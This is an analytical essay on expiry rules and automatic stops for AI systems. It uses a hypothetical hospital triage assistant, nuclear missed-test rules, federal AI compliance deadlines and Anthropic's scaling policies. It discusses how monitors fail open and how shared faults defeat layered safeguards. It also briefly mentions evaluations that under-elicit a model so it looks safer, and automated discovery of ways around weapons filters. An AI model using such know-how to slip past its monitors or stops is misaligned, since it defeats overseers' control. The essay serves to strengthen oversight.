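Under the hospital's rule, both companies would have had to test their models every 7 days, and each pass would have lasted 14 days. If a company had halted all its tests just before a weekly run, its deployed models would have run for another week and then stopped. A three-week halt would have taken them out of service for about two weeks, even though they hadn't changed. The company could have avoided this by resuming the dangerous tests early, so a strict lapse rule would have given it a reason to take the risk that the halt was meant to prevent.

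One solution is to base the rule only on tests that the company can safely run at any time. Testing whether an assistant ranks chest pain as urgent doesn't require internet access or an attack on anyone's computers, so it could continue if cyberattack tests were halted. For models whose essential tests are dangerous, halting them could freeze updates and new tools while the existing service continued for a fixed period.

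A model can become unavailable at short notice even without a test rule. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for roughly 18 days in June 2026. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't enforce the nationality restriction described earlier, not because of a failed or missed test. Users had to switch to another model or do without.

If the hospital's assistant had depended on a model that disappeared for 18 days, nurses would have had to read 5,400 messages themselves, which is 90 hours of work at five hours a day. Using the earlier invented figures, they would have reached about 4 urgent messages too late if everyone was at work, or 36 if two nurses were off sick the whole time. The lapse rule would also have blocked another vendor's model until it passed all ten checks. The hospital can reduce the damage by testing a second model every week, though this roughly doubles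 the cost of testing.

The hospital can also lose the model that grades its tests. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) examines what happens when a vendor retires a model that people have used to make decisions. In a sample of 22 retirements at three providers, the median time from release to retirement was 16.45 months, and the shortest was 3.9 months. A hospital that used a vendor's model as its grader might have to replace the grader every year or two.

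The replacement may not give the same answers. Ku and Siddiqui compared how an old model and the host's recommended replacement decided the same 50 cases. The replacement reversed 19 decisions (38%) and approved 6 cases, compared with the old model's 23. Repeating the same question to the same model rarely changed its decision, so random variation explains little of the difference. But the comparison was an afterthought that used answers Siddiqui had collected for another purpose, and the two models ran with different settings. With only 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the reversal rate runs from 26% to 52%.

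If a new grader were that much stricter, the hospital's assistant could fail its checks on the day of the switch even though it hadn't changed. A more lenient grader could pass a faulty assistant. The hospital should run both graders on the same answers for several weeks before the old one is retired, and have a clinician settle the disagreements. A vendor's retirement notice gives the hospital time to do this, but only if someone there knows that the grader is a separate model with its own retirement date.

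### Why a stop might not happen

In the worst known case of an expired certificate, the system kept running without a security check. In 2017, attackers took personal data on more than 140 million people from Equifax, a US credit-reporting company. Equifax had a device to inspect encrypted traffic on its network, but the device's certificate had expired, so it let the traffic through uninspected. Congressional investigators later found that this had gone on for many months. Staff noticed the suspicious traffic only after they renewed the certificate.

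When their certificates expired, O2's software failed closed and Equifax's inspection device failed open. The hospital's live monitor could also fail open if its password expired. It would receive no data and raise no alarms, which staff might mistake for a week without problems. To catch this, the enforcement point could require a signal from the monitor every few minutes, much as a train requires one from its driver. If the signal stopped, nurses could confirm the assistant's rankings until someone repaired the monitor.

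A stop may also fail because its timer never starts. JFrog's *Automatic Undeployment* describes a feature of a commercial platform for running AI models. The feature removes a model from the platform if it still hasn't started properly after 30 minutes. Its purpose is to free computing capacity, so it is no safety device, but its exceptions would matter in one:

- If the platform never finds room to run the model, the 30 minutes never begin.
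- If someone updates the deployment by hand during the check, the automatic evaluation stops.
- If the model has run successfully once, the feature won't remove it for crashing later.

Each exception makes sense for saving capacity, but the first would be dangerous in a lapse rule. If the hospital counted its days from the start of the latest scheduled run, a broken scheduler would prevent the deadline from ever arriving. The hospital instead counts from the last completed pass, so a run that never starts can't postpone the stop. The second exception resembles the loophole of adding a space to the prompt after a failure.

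Some stops fail because nobody is responsible for carrying them out. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used engineering safety methods to analyse AI developers' public rules. They combined the rules into a picture of one generic company and looked for actions that no one was clearly responsible for. One named role could expand a system's deployment, but none had the authority to reduce it or to pause, restrict or reroute the system. Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have assigned these responsibilities internally. Still, an outsider couldn't tell who would act, and a new nurse at the hospital on day 15 might not be able to either.

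### One fault behind several safeguards

The hospital could add more safeguards, so that a fault has to get past all of them. Suppose the ten checks, the live monitor and the nurses' corrections each miss 10% of serious faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of them. But one mistake might cause all three to miss the same fault. For example, the checks, the monitor and the nurses' training might all be based on the hospital's written definition of "urgent", which might omit a symptom.

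Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed design for controlling high-impact AI systems, gives a bound for this. Let γ be the highest plausible chance of a common problem that could make every safeguard fail, and let ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ be the chances that each safeguard misses a fault when there is no such problem. If the misses are otherwise independent, then:

chance that all three miss ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × ε₃

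With γ at 2% and each safeguard missing 10%, the bound is:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 2.1%

This is about 21 times the figure for fully independent safeguards. Even if the hospital improves each safeguard to miss only 1% of faults, the bound falls only slightly, to 2.0%. A hospital that wants to guarantee a figure below 1% therefore has to reduce γ. Eslamimehr recommends safeguards from different vendors, trained on different data and based on separate policies.

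Safeguards can also overlap without failing together completely. For two safeguards that each miss 10%, independence would give a joint miss rate of 1%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the rate is:

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 5.5%

These formulas are only as accurate as their inputs, and γ is hard to estimate because faults that several safeguards miss together are rare. The hospital could look for them by planting faults, as it does to test its checks, and recording which safeguards miss the same ones. It should also examine the stop itself. If the enforcement point, the alerts and the log all take the date from one time service, and that service gets stuck on day 9, no warning will go out and the stop will not take effect.

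Extra safeguards can also cause more false stops. If each of three safeguards can stop the assistant by itself, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm in a given week, the hospital will have about 1.5 false stops a year, compared with 0.5 for a single safeguard. Requiring two safeguards to trigger before the assistant stops would prevent most of these, but a fault that only one safeguard could detect would then never stop the assistant.

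### How US nuclear plants treat a missed test

The nuclear industry has had to decide for decades how to treat a missed test. Plant operators regularly test standby equipment, such as pumps and emergency generators, that has to work in an accident. Originally, if they missed a test, they could be required to treat the equipment as broken and perhaps to shut the plant down.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, decided that this was too strict. In a 1987 letter to plant operators, *Sections 3.0 and 4.0 of the Standard Technical Specifications (STS)*, its staff reasoned that the vast majority of tests show that the equipment works, so a missed test mostly means that nobody has confirmed this recently. They recommended allowing up to 24 hours to carry out the test before the operator had to act as if the equipment had failed. They chose this limit by engineering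 judgement and knew that it would sometimes be too short, in which case the operator would have to ask for relief.

The NRC (2001) later proposed a longer delay at the industry's request. An operator who discovers a missed test could have 24 hours or the normal test interval, whichever is longer. For a monthly test, the limit would rise from a day to a month. NRC staff then offered the change to plants generally, and the NRC approved it for one plant that had applied in July 2002.

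The reasoning rests on a comparison of risks. A plant may have to change how its equipment is set up, or even shut down, to carry out a test, and that can be more dangerous than waiting. The staff also relied on missed tests being a very small fraction of all tests. They attached several conditions:

- The operator must have missed the test unintentionally, and may not use the delay to make the schedule more convenient.
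- Equipment that the operator knows to be broken doesn't qualify.
- The operator should do the test at the first reasonable opportunity.
- If the delay exceeds 24 hours, the operator must evaluate the risk and manage it, using numerical estimates for important equipment.
- Each missed test goes into the plant's programme for correcting problems, where inspectors can see whether the number is rising.

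Applied to the hospital, the nuclear rule would give almost the same deadline as the 14-day pass. A plant's specifications, published by the NRC, also allow the normal interval to run over by 25%. The hospital's run is due on day 7, so the extension would move it to day 8.75. If someone noticed the missed run then, a delay of another 7 days would end on day 15.75. The hospital's 7 days of slack therefore serve much the same purpose as the delay at a nuclear plant, and stopping on day 15 is less abrupt than it looks.

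The nuclear delay differs in that it starts when someone discovers the missed test. If nobody noticed for three months, the operator could still have a full interval after that. This works at nuclear plants because inspectors review their records and missed tests are rare. In a hospital where the only person who knew how to run the checks had left, nobody might notice a missed test and the delay might never start, so copying the nuclear rule without the inspectors would be unwise.

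The equipment also differs in how often it runs. A standby pump does nothing on most days, so a hidden fault harms nobody until an accident. A faulty assistant can misrank messages every day, so waiting does more harm. But staff have more chances to notice a fault in the assistant, because nurses see some of its mistakes.

The NRC staff used a simple formula for the average chance that standby equipment is broken when someone needs it:

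average unavailability = ½ × failure rate × test interval

The formula includes ½ because a fault lasts, on average, half an interval before the next test. If the hospital's assistant develops two serious faults a year, weekly tests give ½ × (2/365) × 7 = 1.9%, close to the 2% chance of a fault assumed earlier. Testing every two weeks would double the 1.9%.

### How often the hospital should test

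The same average delay helps to determine the best interval between tests. Testing more often shortens it, but each run costs money and may cause a false stop. Let:

- T be the number of days between tests;
- c be the cost of a test;
- q be the chance that a run causes a false stop;
- F be the cost of a false stop;
- λ be the number of faults per day;
- h be the harm per day while the assistant has a fault.

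Each run costs c plus, on average, qF in false stops, and there is one run every T days. Faults appear at a rate of λ per day, and each does harm for T/2 days on average. The total is:

cost per day = (c + qF)/T + λhT/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives:

T = √(2(c + qF)/(λh))

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a test costs $5,000, a false stop costs $200,000, there are two faults a year and a fault does $50,000 of harm a day. Then λh is (2/365) × 50,000, or about $274 a day. The earlier estimate for a sound assistant taking all ten checks gave q = 9.6%, so:

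T = √(2 × (5,000 + 0.096 × 200,000)/274) ≈ 13 days

If the hospital repeats a failed check before stopping the assistant, q falls to 0.1% and the best interval to about 6 days.

| Chance of a false stop per run | Best interval | Yearly cost at that interval | Yearly cost with weekly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6% | 13 days | $1.33 million | $1.61 million |
| 0.1% | 6 days | $0.62 million | $0.62 million |

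Better tests are therefore worth far more to the hospital than a better schedule. Reducing false stops saves about $1 million a year with weekly tests, while moving from weekly tests to the best interval saves at most $0.28 million. The table leaves out the cost of justified stops because, under these assumptions, their number doesn't depend on the interval.

The formula assumes that faults appear at a constant rate, that all days with a fault are equally harmful, and that all false stops are equally harmful. It also assumes that every run detects any fault present. If each run instead detects a fault with probability d, independently of other runs, the average delay rises from T/2 to T × (1/d − 1/2). With the earlier detection rates, the best interval becomes about 12 days for a single run (90%) and about 5 days when a failed check must fail again (81%).

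The calculation so far covers failed tests, and a lapse needs a separate one. With two faults a year, the chance that one has appeared since day 0 is more than 7% by the end of day 14. Letting the assistant run for one more day would then do about $4,000 of expected harm. If the test server will be working again tomorrow, a stop that costs $200,000 would cost far more than the harm it prevents.

The expected harm grows the longer the test is missing, because faults have more time to appear. It reaches the cost of the stop after about four more weeks, and after another year it would be about $11 million if nobody noticed the faults in some other way. On these figures, stopping on day 15 does more harm than it prevents if people would soon have run the test anyway, but far less if they would have forgotten it.

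## Do organisations keep to the rule? Evidence from deadlines and pledges

The hospital's staff might soon run a late test, or they might forget it. Real deadlines give some evidence of which is more likely. In the closest case, US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document certain safety practices for their AI systems or stop using those systems. AI companies have also published testing intervals and promises to pause, and Anthropic has since changed its own versions of both.

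### A year to comply or stop

The deadline comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's budget office (OMB) known as M-25-21. It gave agencies 365 days to document minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. If the hospital belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), its assistant would probably count as high-impact.

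For each high-impact use, an agency has to:

- test the system before deployment;
- assess its likely effects, have someone who didn't help develop it review the assessment, and get a signature from the person who accepts the risk;
- keep monitoring it for problems;
- train the staff who operate it;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- give people a human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
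- let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate.

If a use doesn't meet these requirements, the agency "must safely discontinue" it. As with the hospital's lapse, nobody has to find a fault first. But a person has to carry out the stop, and the April 2026 deadline applied only once. Agencies must update their assessments periodically, but OMB set no interval after which a test expires.

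The memorandum also allows exceptions. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short, the agency's chief AI officer has certified it, and the agency applies the minimum practices where it can. The officer can also waive a requirement after deciding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still valid.

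### How agencies met the deadline or avoided it

In *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop reports contacting 28 agencies soon after the deadline. The VA had the most evidence of compliance. It had filled in nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had also retired four uses or moved them back to a pre-deployment stage, where the requirements don't apply. If it withdrew no others, those four were about 4% of the original 94.

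The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short, and NASA said it had removed such uses. So some agencies apparently withdraw AI systems because of a deadline, even if no software forces them to. The VA might have retired some of its four uses even without the deadline.

Other agencies stopped classifying some uses as high-impact, so the requirements no longer applied to them. The Department of Energy did this in its April inventory (the public list of its AI uses) for its two deployed high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same with a system for managing records. These changes may have been correct, since an office assistant that drafts emails is unlikely to be a principal basis for decisions about people's rights. But the inventories don't show whether an agency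 was correcting a mistake or avoiding work.

Waivers were rare. FedScoop describes one, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that finds lessons learned in documents. The Department of Energy's chief AI officer had waived the independent review, although the department didn't classify the tool as high-impact and so apparently didn't need a waiver. Perhaps few agencies needed one, or perhaps other ways to avoid the requirements were less trouble. A waiver removes one or more requirements, but it needs a risk assessment, a report to OMB and a yearly check. If an agency instead reclassifies a use as not high-impact, none of the requirements for high-impact uses apply. For types of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact, an official has to explain the reclassification in writing and the agency has to publish a summary, but OMB receives the explanation only if it asks.

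Some high-impact uses remained on the lists with gaps in their records. The EPA's one deployed high-impact use hadn't met all the requirements. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still being developed and that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining uses.

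At least five departments neither replied nor posted an updated inventory: Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security. Homeland Security's AI uses include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and check their identity against a biometric database. The department had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, didn't accept the shutdown as an excuse, because everyone had known the deadline. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, added that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

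These departments may have followed the practices without reporting them, and they may have published their inventories later. Even a complete inventory is weak evidence of safety, because a hospital could truthfully fill in the testing field after trying its assistant on only 29 messages.

### If a switch had read the inventories

No mechanism switched anything off on 3 April. But suppose OMB had controlled a switch that cut off every high-impact use that had neither a complete record nor a waiver in the inventory.

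| What the agency did | Likely effect of the switch |
|---|---|
| Completed the record | None on the day, but more pressure beforehand to fill in the fields |
| Withdrew the use | The same result, with proof that the system was off |
| Reclassified the use | None, because the switch would ignore it |
| Granted a waiver | None, unless OMB could reject the waiver |
| Left gaps in the record | The system stops until the agency fills them |
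| Published nothing | The system stops, if OMB knows that it exists |

The switch would have made the biggest difference for the agencies that published nothing. The hospital's rule treats a configuration without a record as lapsed, and the same rule would have stopped Mobile Fortify. But OMB would have needed its own list of systems, because it can't cut off one that no agency has reported. It would also have needed a way to cut systems off, such as control over the accounts agencies use to reach their AI services.

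Some of those stops might have done harm. If a shutdown kept staff from updating the records, the missing entries would have switched off systems that other staff still needed. Agencies would also have had more reason to reclassify a system, or to fill in a field carelessly, once they knew that leaving it empty would stop the system. Automation can enforce the consequence of breaking the rule, but the agencies would still have supplied all the information that triggers it.

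### Anthropic's longer intervals

Anthropic set its own deadlines, in a voluntary document called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The rule on timing has changed several times.

| Version | In effect from | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Evaluate after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every 3 months |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Make a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase, or after 6 months of other improvements |
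| 3.0 | February 2026 | Publish a Risk Report on all publicly deployed models every 3 to 6 months |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Same interval, but the report may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication |

Effective compute is a measure of the computing power behind a model, adjusted for more efficient training methods.

Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit, according to its public log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). It said the delay had allowed better testing, and it extended the interval to six months so that teams wouldn't have to rush. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the shorter interval had led teams to prioritise frequent testing over better methods.

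That reason is plausible, but Anthropic didn't have to double the interval to deal with a 3-day delay. Its schedule had no slack, because each test was due on the day the old result ran out. Anthropic could have planned a test every 91 days and kept each result valid for 105. That would have given it two weeks of slack, and no valid result would have been more than 105 days old, compared with about 182 under the new interval.

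*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary, objects to another change in version 2.0. Anthropic promised to test models "routinely" to see whether they needed a comprehensive assessment, but set no dates for these tests. The commentary favours a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

If an automatic stop had enforced the original rule, Anthropic's models would have gone out of service for three days, or its staff would have rushed the evaluations to avoid that. Neither would have done much for safety if the company was right that the delay posed minimal risk. Anthropic also admitted that some of the evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, such as giving it several attempts and using the best one. This was a more serious weakness because it can make a model look less dangerous than it is, and checking whether tests finish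 on time wouldn't reveal it.

Anthropic has kept to its newest schedule so far. The first Risk Report accompanied version 3.0 in February, and the second was out by 15 August. The second described the situation on 15 July, which thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter commentary, calls "quite a while" ago at the current pace of AI. At the longest interval the policy allows, the evidence in a report could be about seven months old when the next one replaces it:

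6 months between reports + 30 days before publication = about 7 months

Anthropic can also publish a Risk Report that finds high risk and still keep its models in service, as long as it explains why the benefits justify that. If a report is late, the policy doesn't require the company to restrict any model.

### Filters that were off for eleven months

The August report described a much worse lapse than the three-day one in 2024. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were off for contractors' traffic for eleven months, or about 400,000 chats a day. Anthropic also downgraded the verdict from its February report, which suggests that the report's writers had not accounted for the gap.

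Regular reporting brought the problem to light, and Anthropic disclosed it, but an automatic check could have limited the damage far more. If the system that served the contractors had been set to stop responding without a signal from the filter, the gap might have lasted minutes. Such a stop would rely on live signals, like the hospital's check on its monitor, and would have helped only if it had covered the contractors' traffic as well as the public's.

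An automatic stop would probably have helped more in this case than in any of the others here. Software can continuously check something as simple as whether a filter is running, and there is no sign that anyone weighed the risk and chose to leave the filters off.

### The pledge to pause

In its earlier policies, Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach the next level of capability and it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. This description comes from *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

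Anthropic's promise always had exceptions. In 2023, the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024, it widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* also allowed interim measures if the company couldn't apply the next set of safeguards immediately.

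Version 3.0 dropped the promise. In a post published with it, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- It was often unclear whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory study was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.
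- Governments had acted slowly, and US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND considers protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

In the new policy, Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund point out that the old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

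They still worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning because the company would have had to give something up. A report in which the company admits high risk and then justifies deployment would get much less attention. They feared that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding similar reports. They also argued that if only joint action can work, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

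In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that the critic Nathan Calvin listed the loss of the commitment to slow or stop among his complaints about Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by citing sacrifices the company had made, including strict biological filtering and delaying its Mythos model. Those decisions suggest that a company will sometimes make sacrifices for safety without a binding rule, as OpenAI did when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. But we can't infer from one voluntary sacrifice what a company will do next time.

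Williams and Freund ended up fairly positive about Anthropic's policy change, because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise the company wouldn't follow. Their defence counts against pledges in general, since even these sympathetic observers had already thought a pause unlikely. The case doesn't show that Anthropic broke its rule, however, because the company changed the policy before it reached the higher levels of capability.

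An automatic stop would have needed a more exact promise. Anthropic had deliberately left the safeguards for its later levels largely undefined, so software could not have checked whether they were in place. Given the uncertain biology results, a rule that stops a model when tests show it is dangerous would have left the model running, but a rule that stops a model unless tests show the risk is low would have switched it off.

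The new policy keeps a narrower commitment. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors have strong safeguards, it will also delay if necessary to match them. Anthropic judges for itself whether these conditions hold.

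In place of its old promise, Anthropic publishes safety goals and grades its own progress on them. One goal was to develop an automated method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters by 1 January 2027. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed it on 6 October 2026. So Anthropic can meet a public deadline, at least when it wants to do the work and doesn't have to withdraw a product.

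### When other developers test

Most other developers tie their evaluations to events. The table uses the policies that METR compared in December 2025, and some companies may have revised theirs since.

| Developer | What leads to an evaluation | Fixed interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A new frontier model, a large step in what its agents can do, or a significant change in how people can use a model | None |
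| Google DeepMind | The first release of a new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new abilities | None |
| Amazon | Training, a release, or a major update that could add capabilities | None |
| Meta | The first test version of a model, with more tests if it performs well enough | None |
| Magic | A score above 50% on a coding test | None |
| G42 | Points throughout a model's life, with deeper tests if the first ones don't rule out danger | None |
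| Naver | A sixfold rise in performance | A goal of 3 months |
| Microsoft | Points during and after initial training, and before release | 6 months for a first-stage assessment |

A model that nobody changes may never be due for another test under the policies with no fixed interval. OpenAI's policy comes closest to covering changes around a model, because it can require a new assessment when the company adds major features or lets customers retrain the model.

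California's SB 53 also gives large developers some choice of schedule. They must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months by default or on another "reasonable schedule" they specify. The state at least knows the schedule, so it could notice a missed date.

### Who can edit the rule

In all these cases, the organisation that would have to stop also has some control over whether it must. Federal agencies classify their own AI uses and grant their own waivers. Anthropic sets its own evaluation intervals and thresholds, and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. An automatic stop wouldn't change this if the organisation could edit the settings.

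Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body. Anthropic has to publish a change by the day it takes effect, so it can announce a weaker rule and start using it the same day. The company issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

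Most of those changes were small, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to two danger thresholds since the February report. One threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. In July, Anthropic clarified that steady progress wouldn't cross it, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It reasoned that a steady trend might simply continue. The clarification may be sensible, but Anthropic made it about a threshold that its own models might cross.

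Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, although people could easily think the company was binding itself.

Outside review helps only partly. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could find a late report, but the report would count as on time if the board had extended the deadline the week before.

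For a switch to bind the hospital, someone else would have to control the validity period, decide which systems the rule covers and approve waivers. A regulator or the company that hosts the model could do this, as long as the hospital can't overrule it. Whoever does this would also need their own list of the hospital's AI systems and a way to check that the test records are genuine.

Independence from the hospital isn't enough if the holder has its own reason to keep the assistant running. A hosting company, for example, earns money from every message. OMB would have had mixed aims too, because M-25-21 also directs agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary bureaucracy. An outside holder can make mistakes, and may take longer to correct them because it doesn't know the hospital, so the hospital would need an agreed way to get a quick decision.

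### What would settle it

The federal inventories and Anthropic's log are valuable partly because so few organisations publish anything comparable. But they don't show how often a rule required a stop and what happened next. To find that out, each organisation would have to publish:

- how many systems the rule covered at the start of the year, and how many it later reclassified;
- how many evaluations were due, and how many were late enough to cause a lapse;
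- how many lapses led to a stop, a waiver or no action;
- how often someone overrode a stop, changed the validity period or renewed a waiver;
- how long each system ran without a valid pass.

The first item prevents a misleading compliance rate. Suppose an agency starts with ten high-impact uses, completes the requirements for four and reclassifies the other six. It can then report that 100% of its high-impact uses comply, although only four of the original ten met the requirements. An auditor could check whether the six were reclassified correctly.

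One hospital would produce too few lapses to learn from. By the formula used for clean trials, 29 lapses in a row that all end in a stop would put the share of lapses that don't end in a stop below about 10%, if the lapses are independent and similar. A hospital with one lapse a year would need 29 years to reach that number. The VA's 90 uses, at one lapse a year each, would reach it in about four months, so pooling the figures could provide an answer fairly quickly.

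Researchers would also need to compare switches that organisations hold themselves with switches that someone else holds. A simple comparison could mislead, because an organisation that gives up control of its switch is probably already more careful. A better study would follow the same organisations before and after they hand over control. If most lapses led to waivers before the change and to stops afterwards, that would show that who holds the switch matters. If nearly all lapses led to stops in both periods, the hospital could reasonably keep its own switch.
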